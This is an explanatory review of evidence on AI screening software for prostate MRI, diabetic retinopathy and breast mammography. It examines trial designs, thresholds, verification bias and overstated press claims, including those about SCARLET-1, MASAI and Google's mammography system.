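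Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, compared their system with 62 radiologists from 20 countries on 400 scans. The reference standard was biopsy results and at least three years of follow-up. The system had an AUC of 0.91, and the radiologists had 0.86. At the radiologists' average specificity of 57.7 percent, the system found 6.8 percent more clinically significant cancers. At the radiologists' average sensitivity of 89.4 percent, it produced 50.4 percent fewer false positives.

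The system did less well in the paper's second comparison, which used 1,000 scans, including those 400. The researchers compared it with the original readings by the hospitals' own radiologists, who knew the patient's history and could consult colleagues. At the same sensitivity of 96.1 percent, the system's specificity was 68.9 percent and the radiologists' was 69.0 percent. The abstract states that non-inferiority was "not confirmed", although the confidence interval for the difference went no lower than minus four points and the margin was five. By the usual rule the system was non-inferior, but nothing suggests that it was better.

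The hospital readings had both higher sensitivity and higher specificity than the 62 radiologists' readings. This may be partly because the hospital readings helped decide who got a biopsy, which tends to make them look more accurate. The patient's history and advice from colleagues probably helped too. The second comparison is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to know whether the software would improve on its present care.

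Radboudumc, the Dutch hospital that coordinated the study, left that comparison out of its press release, *AI better detects prostate cancer on MRI than radiologists* (2024). The release also says that AI could halve the number of biopsies, but even the first comparison doesn't support that. On the 400 scans, the average radiologist would have sent about 119 men with significant cancer and 113 without it for a biopsy. Halving the second group would save 57 of the 232 biopsies, about a quarter. Compared with the hospitals' own readings, AI would have saved almost no biopsies.

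Huisman, who co-led the 2024 study, warns in *Deep learning–assisted prostate cancer detection on bi-parametric MRI* that many AI papers compare their systems with "experts" whose AUC is 0.70 to 0.80. One reported beating radiologists whose AUC was 0.50, the score for guessing. He puts the AUC of experts at his own centre at 0.90. The 62 radiologists were a far stronger panel than most, but the system's lead over Huisman's colleagues might have been very small.

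The 2024 test also provided little evidence of how the AI would perform at other hospitals, because three of the four centres that supplied the test scans had also supplied training scans.

### Three new populations

The follow-up study, SCARLET-1, appeared in *Radiology* in October 2026. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, reports that the researchers developed a new system, PI-CAI-2B, on 18,471 scans and tested it on men from three earlier clinical trials. According to the study plan by Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*, the 2024 system combined five algorithms and took about half an hour per scan, while PI-CAI-2B is an updated version of one of those algorithms and takes four to seven minutes.

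| | PRIME | STHLM3-MRI | IP1-PROSTAGRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men tested | 476 | 1,108 | 390 |
| Setting | Suspected cancer, 18 cities | Screening in Stockholm, MRI after a blood test | Screening in and near London, MRI as a first test |
| Share with significant cancer, percent | 30 | 17 | 4 |
| AUC of the system | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Agreement with the diagnosis: system, percent | 83.0 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
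| Agreement expected of an average radiologist, percent | 67.5 | 74.6 | 73.0 |
| Agreement if the answer is always "no cancer", percent | 70 | 83 | 96 |

The AUCs are close to one another and not far below the 0.91 from 2024, so the system's ability to rank men by risk largely carried over. The study's main measure was agreement, the share of men for whom the system's yes or no matched their diagnosis. The system passed if the whole confidence interval for its agreement was above a threshold set five points below the radiologists' expected agreement.

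PI-CAI-2B passed easily in all three groups, but so would a program that answered "no cancer" for every man. In the London group, where cancer was rare, that program would have agreed with the diagnosis more often than PI-CAI-2B did. The program's AUC would have been 0.5, so the AUCs are much better evidence for PI-CAI-2B than the main result is.

Nor did any radiologist earn the figures in the table's second-last row. Saha and colleagues calculated them from the 62 radiologists' readings in the 2024 study, adjusting only for how common cancer was. The 62 had agreed with the diagnosis for 89.5 percent of men with significant cancer and 58.1 percent of the others, which for PRIME gives

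0.30 × 89.5 + 0.70 × 58.1 = 67.5 percent

This assumes that radiologists would find the men in the new trials as easy to classify as the men in the Dutch and Norwegian scans.

Hall opens by saying that AI may offer "enhanced detection" compared with radiologists, and cites PRIME, in which the system's agreement was more than 15 points higher than theirs. The choice of threshold probably explains most or all of this lead. Radiologists call many scans suspicious because they don't want to miss cancers, and each false alarm lowers their agreement. The researchers used Youden's index to choose the software's threshold, maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity.

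A simulation in the study plan shows how much the choice of threshold matters when 30 percent of men have cancer. A system with an AUC of 0.85 agrees with the diagnosis in 77.2 percent of cases at Youden's threshold. At the threshold that matches the radiologists' specificity, it agrees in only 67.0 percent, slightly below the 67.5 percent expected of a radiologist. Even a system with a nearly perfect AUC of 0.99 agrees in only 69.9 percent of cases at that specificity.

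The researchers concluded that the system's performance was "comparable to standard-of-care radiology readings". Hall's article repeats this conclusion further down, and it fits the evidence better than the article's opening does.

### One threshold, opposite results

The system's results differed more between the two screening groups than the AUCs show. At a stricter threshold, its sensitivity was 73 to 76 percent and its specificity was 88 to 90 percent. At this threshold, it found about 26 percent more high-grade cancers than the radiologists in Stockholm but caused more than twice as many unnecessary biopsies. In London, it cut unnecessary biopsies by more than 19 percent and found a similar number of significant cancers.

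Prevalence affects how many biopsies a screening programme has to do for each cancer it finds. With a sensitivity of 75 percent and a specificity of 89 percent, the system would find about 128 cancers and raise 91 false alarms per 1,000 men in a population like Stockholm's. In a population like London's, it would find 30 cancers and raise 106 false alarms per 1,000 men.

But prevalence alone can't explain why the comparison with radiologists reversed, because the system and the radiologists examined the same men. If cancer becomes rarer, the number of cancers each finds falls by the same proportion. For the comparison to reverse, the accuracy or threshold of the system, the radiologists or both must have changed.

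The Stockholm radiologists may simply have been more reluctant to recommend a biopsy. Suppose, using invented figures, that they had 60 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, and the software had 76 and 89 percent. The software would find 27 percent more cancers and raise 2.2 times as many false alarms, much as in the study. Yet under the bell-curve model that put radiologists A and B on one ROC curve, the Stockholm radiologists and the software would both have an AUC of about 0.91. The software could therefore have produced the Stockholm result without detecting anything that the radiologists couldn't.

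The London result looks like a real improvement, since the system reduced biopsies without missing more cancers. But it is less certain because it rests on only about 16 cancers (4 percent of 390 men). If the system found 12 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 50 to 90 percent, so detection reported as "similar" could actually be much better or worse.

### Scanners, patients and luck

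Performance also varied between hospitals. In a short summary of the study, *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening*, Yesil (2026) reports that the AUC was below 0.80 at 28 percent of 25 sites and at least 0.90 at 32 percent. In a Dutch news report, *AI spoort prostaatkanker op met wisselend resultaat*, Van den Elsen (2026) quotes Huisman's conclusion that good results in one hospital don't automatically mean the software is equally reliable in another.

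That conclusion is sensible, but chance may explain much of these percentages. Neither article gives the number of men at each site. PRIME included 476 men in 18 cities, an average of about 26 per city, of whom about eight had significant cancer. At a site of that size, the measured AUC of a system with a true AUC of 0.86 would have a margin of error of about 0.18 either way. If all 25 sites had been that small, roughly a quarter would have scored below 0.80 and a third above 0.90 by chance, even if the software worked equally well everywhere. Chance would explain less of the variation if the sites were larger.

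The evidence about image quality is stronger because it pools data from men at many sites. According to Yesil, the AUC was 0.88 on the best scans and 0.78 on poor ones, while age, ethnicity and similar factors changed it by only 0.02 on average. Yilmaz, Harmon and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of a previously developed deep learning-based prostate lesion detection algorithm*, tested their software on scans that patients had brought from other institutions. It performed only modestly, and it too detected suspicious areas better when the diffusion images, which show how water moves through tissue, were of higher quality. But poor scans are also harder for radiologists to read, so a lower AUC for the software doesn't show whether radiologists would do better. A hospital with an old scanner needs to know how both perform on its scans.

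Yilmaz and colleagues' software also found large tumours more easily, so a hospital that sees men at a later stage of disease may get better results from the same product. The reason for the scan also matters. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of prostate MRI software on 600 patients. The software's overall AUC was 0.813, but it was significantly lower for men under active surveillance, whose doctors monitor a known cancer instead of treating it at once. SCARLET-1 can't show how PI-CAI-2B performs on such men, because the researchers excluded anyone with an earlier prostate cancer diagnosis from the three test groups.

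### Cancers that nobody counts

Doctors seldom biopsy a man whose scan looks normal. If the radiologist missed a cancer, the cancer usually goes unrecorded and the reading counts as correct. This is called verification bias. In SCARLET-1, 33 percent of the men in PRIME, 67 percent in the Stockholm group and 59 percent in the London group had neither a biopsy nor follow-up to confirm that they were healthy.

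Suppose that 100 men have significant cancer. Radiologists flag 85 of them. Software flags 78 of those 85 and 10 men the radiologists missed, for a total of 88, so it is slightly more sensitive. But if only the men flagged by radiologists have a biopsy, the records contain just 85 cancers. The radiologists' measured sensitivity is then 100 percent and the software's is 92 percent, and the 10 cancers that only the software found count as false alarms.

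For this reason, Saha and colleagues chose to measure agreement rather than test whether the system was more accurate than the radiologists. If a man had no biopsy, they used the consensus of at least two expert radiologists as his diagnosis. Agreement can be measured for every man, but for most men in the two screening groups it shows only whether the software's result matches the radiologists' conclusion.

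To calculate the AUCs, the researchers assumed that about 3 percent of unverified men had a significant cancer, and adjusted each man's probability for his age and blood test result. They then assigned cancers at random according to these probabilities, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. In the London group, this added about seven assumed cancers to some 16 known ones, so the AUC of 0.84 depends noticeably on the assumption. The method ignores the scans, so it also can't credit the software with detecting tumours that radiologists overlooked.

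Other researchers treat unverified men as healthy. *AI powered prostate cancer detection*, which tested a commercial product on 252 patients at six sites, assumed that men with a negative MRI and no biopsy had no cancer. This was probably true for most of them, since about 90 percent had a blood-test result that was reassuring for the size of their prostate. But the assumption still favours the radiologists whose readings spared these men a biopsy, because it treats those readings as correct.

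Verification bias can hide an advantage of AI, while the choice of threshold in SCARLET-1 exaggerated one. Following every man for several years, as in the 2024 study, reduces this bias. A new trial, PARADIGM, may also help. MedImaging International's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* (2026) reports that University College London is leading the trial, which tests AI against expert radiologists on new patients in several countries.

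### Retinal photographs

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness, has a longer record of such tests. A camera photographs the back of the eye, and a trained person or software decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist.

*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review, describes the 2016 study that made this software famous, in which Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a network on more than 128,000 retinal photographs. On two separate test sets, the network's sensitivity for disease that needed a referral was above 96 percent, and its specificity was above 93 percent. According to the review, these figures approached or exceeded those of individual ophthalmologists.

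*Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, another review, gives the same study's result as 90.3 percent sensitivity and 98.1 percent specificity. The two pairs of figures most likely come from different thresholds. With the first pair, the software would miss up to 4 of 100 patients with the disease and wrongly refer up to 70 of 1,000 without it. With the second, it would miss about 10 of 100 and wrongly refer 19 of 1,000. A clinic could not tell from either review that it would have to choose between these error rates.

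Later studies tested such software on new patients. According to the Croatian review, Ting and colleagues tested a system on nearly 72,000 images from Singapore's screening programme and ten multi-ethnic groups, and found an AUC of 0.936 for detecting disease that needed a referral. The product IDx-DR reached 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity in 900 people at ten primary-care sites. The US Food and Drug Administration then authorised it in 2018 as the first AI device to detect the disease without a doctor's interpretation.

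The figures can't show that Google's network is better than IDx-DR, because the two were tested on different patients, with different cameras and reference standards. The many studies listed in *Real-World Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a 2026 review, have the same limitation. Some compare software with ophthalmologists and others with trained graders, in settings that range from Indian communities to European screening programmes.

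Researchers have to run products on the same photographs to compare them. In *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms*, Grzybowski and Brona (2021) compared IDx-DR with a competitor, Retinalyze, on images from a local screening programme. They knew of only two earlier direct comparisons. They deliberately used an unrepresentative sample, which included every patient whose screening had found disease needing a referral. This sample can show which product detects more of that disease, but not how many false referrals either would cause per working day.

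A larger test in 2021 ran seven algorithms on retinal photographs of US veterans and found wide differences in their sensitivity. All seven were run on the same patients, so the differences came from the software and its thresholds. An algorithm with low sensitivity might have had higher specificity, so a clinic would need to know both for each algorithm. The test also couldn't show how far any algorithm's performance had dropped from its developer's own study, unless both used the same version and threshold.

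A 2020 field study of Google's retinal screening system in Thai clinics found that many photographs were too poor for it to grade. Test sets often leave such images out, which makes software look better than it will be in use. In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the software can't grade a fifth of the photographs, both among patients who have the disease and among those who don't.

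| | Ungradable photographs left out | Patients with ungradable photographs sent home | The same patients referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, percent | 95 | 76 | 96 |
| Specificity, percent | 90 | 92 | 72 |
| False referrals | 72 | 72 | 252 |

The first column shows the results a developer might report. The clinic would get the results in one of the other two columns, and would either miss a quarter of the disease or more than triple its false referrals. Retaking the photograph or asking a human grader would help, but would require some of the labour that the software was meant to save. A fair comparison would also count the photographs that human graders can't read.

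### Should every hospital test the software itself?

Hall's report on SCARLET-1 quotes the researchers as calling local validation and performance monitoring "essential", particularly where the mix of patients is changing. They also advise in their study plan that each centre choose its own threshold, based on its patients and how many follow-up tests it can carry out. The opposite results in Stockholm and London support this advice. A hospital that adopted the published threshold without testing it locally might have more than twice as many unnecessary biopsies as before.

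The difficulty is finding enough patients. To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin of *d*, a hospital needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

cases. If sensitivity is around 90 percent and the hospital wants to know it to within five points, *n* is about 138 men with significant cancer. The table shows how many men it would have to include to get that many. The last column is for a less demanding aim, which is to have an 80 percent chance of noticing that sensitivity has fallen from 90 to 80 percent.

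| Share of men with significant cancer | Men needed to measure sensitivity to within 5 points | Men needed to notice a fall to 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent, as in PRIME | about 460 | about 285 |
| 17 percent, as in Stockholm | about 810 | about 500 |
| 4 percent, as in London | about 3,460 | about 2,140 |

A busy referral hospital might manage the first row. A small hospital that screens healthy men could need many years to do the same. It would also have to find the cancers in men with normal scans, either through biopsies that most of them don't need or by following the men for years, during which the vendor would probably replace the software.

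Measuring agreement with radiologists takes far fewer men, because every scan counts toward it. With 476 men, the margin of error is about four percentage points. But a program that always answers "no cancer" would have passed on this measure.

A small local test can also lead a hospital to the wrong decision. If 25 hospitals each tried a good system on 26 men and rejected it when the AUC was below 0.80, about six would reject it by chance. If the system were poor, some would approve it because their cases happened to be easy. A threshold tuned on so few patients would be equally unreliable.

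Replication is easier in retinal screening than in prostate MRI, because graders can check the photographs without a biopsy. Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, took about four weeks to enrol patients for a test in Dominica's screening programme. However, when graders set the reference standard, their mistakes become part of it.

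For prostate MRI, full validation at every hospital therefore seems unrealistic, but a hospital can do some useful checks alone. It can measure the quality of its scans, the share of scans the software can't process and the share of men the software flags. At the stricter threshold, the share flagged should be about 22 percent in a population like Stockholm's and 14 percent in one like London's, and a hospital could estimate it to within about four percentage points from 400 scans. The hospital couldn't tell from an unexpected figure alone whether the scanner, the patients or the software was responsible, but it would have a reason to investigate before relying on the results. To measure sensitivity, hospitals with similar scanners and patients could pool their cases.

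Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS), has proposed using prostate MRI software while more evidence is collected. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, from October 2026, the urologist Prabhakar Rajan says this evidence should show whether the tools find significant cancers reliably, reduce unnecessary biopsies and work equally well across patient groups and NHS settings. Few hospitals have enough cancers in each group to test whether the tools work equally well using only their own records.

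## Breast screening: from stored images to a randomised trial

National breast screening programmes record far more cancers than any single hospital, so researchers could test AI on them in stages, from stored images to a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. In most European programmes, two readers, usually radiologists, examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the decision is made in a further review called arbitration.

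### Google's claim of 2020

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) reported that a Google system was "capable of surpassing human experts in breast cancer prediction". The study ran the system on stored mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK and 3,097 in the US, and compared its decisions with those radiologists had made at the time. The system's false positive rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than the radiologists' in the UK and 5.7 points lower in the US. Its rate of missed cancers was 2.7 points lower in the UK and 9.4 points lower in the US.

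The UK figures compare the system with only the first of the two readers. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain in detected cancers ran from about -3 to 8.5 percentage points, so the system may have found no more cancers than that reader. The US gains were clearer, but they came from a set of scans with a higher share of cancers than normal screening would include, and one radiologist normally reads each scan in the US.

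In a separate test, six US radiologists read 500 of the American cases. The system had an AUC of 0.740, compared with 0.625 for the average radiologist, and it outperformed all six. The radiologists' average was below even the 0.70 to 0.80 that Huisman criticised in prostate research, but this test was unusually hard because it counted cancers that doctors diagnosed only in the two years or so after the scan.

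### The dispute over missing code

In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected that nobody outside Google could reproduce the work, which they called "a promotion of a closed technology". McKinney and colleagues had withheld their training code because it depended on Google's internal tools. Their paper also left out details of how they trained the network that searches for suspicious areas, one of three in the system. It omitted the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, the length of training, and the settings for randomly altering the training images.

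In their reply, McKinney and colleagues supplied the missing settings and pointed out that any researcher could apply for access to the UK images. They said most of the unreleased code moved data and ran Google's computers, and had little scientific value. They declined to release the trained system, arguing that regulators would probably class it as a medical device and that people might misuse it or extract information about the patients whose scans had trained it. They added that medical technology has to remain commercially sustainable.

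These are reasonable grounds for not putting the system online, but they don't rule out every check. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had also suggested publishing the system's prediction and the correct answer for each case. Statisticians could then have recalculated the results without using the software, but the reply didn't take up this suggestion.

Even complete training code wouldn't have told a screening programme whether the finished product works on its own scans.

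### Retests on new scans

Early retests of AI in breast screening were discouraging. In 2021 Karoline Freeman and colleagues reviewed 12 studies for the *BMJ*. In five small studies, totalling 1,086 women, every AI system was more accurate than a single radiologist. In three large studies, totalling nearly 80,000 women, 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together.

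*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) cites a later systematic review, which concluded that AI alone did as well as radiologists or better. Improvements in the software probably explain part of the change.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of Google's system. Version 1.2 was run on stored scans from 115,973 women at five services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The data were new, but the team was not independent, since several of the researchers work for Google.

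| | First reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, percent | 43.7 | 54.1 |
| Specificity, percent | 95.2 | 94.3 |
| Women recalled, percent | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.54 | 9.33 |

Both sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including some that may not have been visible on the scan. The AI flagged about 200 more women with cancer than the first reader did, but also about 1,000 more women without cancer, so some of its higher sensitivity may come from a lower threshold for flagging a scan.

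The evidence that the AI is more skilled than human readers is stronger for women attending their first screening. The AI recalled 7.1 percent of them, compared with 11.8 percent for the first reader, and detected about as many cancers or more. Readers normally compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which this system can't do, but at a first screening there are no earlier ones.

Kelly and colleagues also describe the AI's specificity as non-inferior, using a margin of five percentage points, which is very wide for screening. The first reader raised a false alarm for 4.8 percent of women without cancer, so software could have done so for 9.7 percent, sending twice as many healthy women for tests, and still have been within the margin. Cushnan, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, used the same margin in an NHS pilot but warned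 that it might be too large.

Cushnan and colleagues also point out that a test set with too many cancers that radiologists originally missed favours AI, while one with too few favours people. Kelly and colleagues found that some services had incomplete records of missed cancers, so they added known cases until each service's set matched its true rate of missed cancers.

### When the scanner changes

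The Google system then ran on new scans at two London services, without anyone using its decisions. It would have recalled 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent. After about two weeks, the researchers had to reset its thresholds. They had chosen the original thresholds using scans from around 2016, and by 2023 the services had newer equipment. In the test on stored scans, the AI had recalled 10.9 percent of women scanned on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3 percent of those scanned on an older model.

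A software update can have the same effect. At a Scottish screening service, an update to the mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women that another AI product would have recalled. The AI hadn't changed, and the human readers' accuracy stayed about the same. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) found that software versions and image settings varied widely across 498 machines in the UK, so these shifts may be hard to avoid.

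Adjusting the threshold doesn't always solve the problem. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a product on 22,673 Swiss scans. At the same threshold, the product flagged 23.5 percent of scans from a Siemens machine but only 5.0 percent from a Philips machine. Even with a threshold chosen for the Philips machine, it detected only 77 percent of cancers, compared with 94 percent for the usual two readers. The comparison includes only 35 cancers, but the developer had trained the product mostly on images from other manufacturers' machines, which may explain the gap.

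### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested what happens when radiologists use AI to decide which women to recall, which a test on stored scans can't show. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results.

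In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. This reduced the number of readings by 44 percent, which implies that about one scan in eight had a second reading.

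The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman's scan has been cleared and before her next screening is due. The researchers followed the women for two years to count these cancers.

Interval cancers are a strong reference standard because they occur in women whom the readers cleared. In the prostate studies, cancers in patients whom the readers cleared often went unrecorded. Interval cancers are usually found through symptoms, whatever the radiologist or the software concluded. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so a lower rate of interval cancers in one group would suggest that its readers had missed fewer. Interval cancers also matter more to patients than most, since they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

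Some interval cancers don't result from mistakes, however. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that some grow quickly after the scan and others don't show up on a mammogram. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) looked back at the earlier scans of 429 women with interval cancers. For 19 percent of the women, the earlier scan showed at least minimal signs of the cancer, and the AI gave that scan the highest risk score and marked the right spot. Even perfect use of such software would therefore leave many interval cancers.

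| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity, percent | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| Specificity, percent | 98.5 | 98.5 |

The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

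338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5 percent

Most of the increase in sensitivity came from detecting more cancers at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4 percent.

AI-supported reading detected 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers than the control group. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some of these women probably benefited, because the next screening would have found their cancer at a later stage. Other cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have harmed the woman. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, treats it as a sign of real benefit that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening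 round should provide better evidence, because the control group should then have more cancers than the AI group if AI mostly brought diagnoses forward.

### A reduction of 12 percent

Many accounts of the trial reported that AI had reduced interval cancers by 12 percent. Lund University, which led the trial, gives this figure alongside the counts of 82 and 93 in its announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The ASCO Post's headline, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, makes the stronger claim that AI caused the difference.

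The figure comes from dividing the two rates:

1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88

The 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 41 percent of the time.

Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test for non-inferiority, with a margin of 20 percent. The result passed narrowly, with the upper end of the interval at 1.18 and the limit at 1.20. The university's count is correct for the women in the trial, but the trial doesn't establish that AI-supported reading lowers the rate for women in general.

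Journalists probably preferred the 12 percent figure because it is easier to explain than non-inferiority. It also makes a small absolute difference sound large, since it amounts to one fewer interval cancer for about every 4,800 women screened. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true reduction of this size.

The same caution applies to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59 in the control group, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than one time in ten. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive.

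A headline can also understate the trial's results. The radiologists using AI found 29 percent more cancers at screening with 44 percent fewer readings. HealthDay's title, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), is accurate, but someone who read only that might conclude that AI merely did no harm.

### Which claims the trial supports

MASAI compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists, so it can't show that AI outperforms radiologists. At least one radiologist read every scan in both groups, and Gommers told The ASCO Post that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI". The trial also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images.

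The trial tested one product in one country, and the researchers didn't collect data on ethnicity. Other research only partly fills this gap. Kelly and colleagues found no consistent differences in how Google's system performed across ethnic groups, but their smallest group, women of mixed ethnicity, included only 21 with cancer. They estimate that a reliable comparison would need 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group.

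MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45 percent. A programme that buys the newer version may therefore detect more cancers than MASAI did, but there is little reason to expect a larger effect on interval cancers.

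### Other prospective studies

The largest prospective study of 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, compared readings with and without AI among 463,094 women in Germany. With AI, radiologists detected about 18 percent more cancers, and a larger share of the women they recalled had cancer. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each scan, rather than having it assigned at random, so the scans read with AI may have differed from the others in ways the analysis didn't fully adjust for.

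ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study, avoided this problem by applying both methods to the same 55,581 women. AI plus one radiologist detected 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists did, according to *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*. The difference from MASAI's 29 percent may be partly due to chance, but the radiologists also used the AI differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD read the scans without seeing the AI's results. In MASAI, they could look again at areas the software had marked.

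These studies indicate that adding AI doesn't reduce the number of cancers detected and probably increases it. Their estimates of the increase differ, and only MASAI has randomised results on interval cancers. The UK has since launched the EDITH trial, which is meant to include nearly 700,000 women.

### Contests or teams

A good result for AI alone may not carry over to a team of AI and human readers. Kelly and colleagues used the stored NHS scans to estimate that 18 to 20 percent more cancers would be flagged if Google's AI replaced the second reader, but this estimate didn't include arbitration.

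Warren and colleagues tested what happens when people review the disagreements. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that needed it among 50,000 women from two of the five services. They made 8,732 decisions, some for the original pairs of human readers and some for pairs in which the AI replaced the second reader. The table shows the percentage of later cancers that each type of pair had flagged on the earlier scan, and the specificity, before and after arbitration.

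| | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 15.4 | 5.9 | 32.4 | 8.8 |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8 | 5.5 | 34.0 | 8.1 |
| Specificity | 91.3 | 96.5 | 88.2 | 96.8 |

Before arbitration, the pairs with AI flagged at least twice as many of these cancers as the human pairs, but most of that advantage disappeared after arbitration. Overall detection rates were 7.8 per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI still reduced reading time by an estimated 36 to 44 percent.

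The arbitrators had good reasons to distrust the AI. They correctly overruled it in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had flagged a woman without cancer, but they also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer. In 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose position was on record, the AI had not marked the right spot. Even when it had, the arbitrators saw only a box on the image, with no score or explanation. Fewer false marks and a confidence score for each box might have helped them keep more of the early detections.

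*Position*, a paper by Kulveit, Leech and colleagues for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that AI researchers should evaluate human-AI teams instead of concentrating on whether systems outperform people. It contends that the current approach steers developers towards replacing people, and that testing teams would lead to systems that complement human abilities. The NHS results support the case for testing teams, because a programme that relied on the AI's own score would have expected many more early detections than it got.

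But team results depend on the people as well as the software. Most of the NHS arbitrators said afterwards that they only "somewhat trusted" the AI, and readers with more experience of it might have kept more of its correct alarms, or more of its false ones. If people overrule the software when it is right, the team's score understates what the software can detect. Trials are also slow, and the software can change before they finish. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and a newer version of the software was available by the time it published its main result almost five years later.

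A programme should mainly test the arrangement it plans to use. If radiologists will make the decisions, a trial like MASAI is the best evidence, and tests of AI alone on stored scans can help choose which products to try and check whether an update has made one worse. Some proposals, however, would leave most scans to the AI alone. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian proposal in which only scans that the AI rates as high-risk would go to a radiologist. On 30,724 stored examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70 percent and missed 2.7 percent of the cancers that radiologists had detected. Nobody would look at the remaining scans, so the safety of this arrangement would depend on how well the AI performs alone.

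## Reporting standards: what a study has to disclose

A screening programme that wants to leave most mammograms to software, as in the Norwegian proposal, needs to know how many cancers the software missed in a test. It also needs to know which version researchers tested, on which women and machines, and at what threshold. Several groups have written reporting guidelines, which list the details researchers should publish so that other people can judge a result.

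A risk-of-bias tool is a set of questions that reviewers use to judge whether a study's design, conduct or analysis could have distorted its result. A legal or regulatory requirement is something a company must do before it may sell or advertise a product.

Suppose a developer tests software only on the clearest X-rays and reports that it beat radiologists. If the paper explains how the developer chose the X-rays, it complies with a reporting guideline on that point. A reviewer using a risk-of-bias tool would still mark the study down, because easy cases can make the software look more accurate than it is. A regulator could refuse to let the developer sell the software based on this evidence, even with full disclosure.

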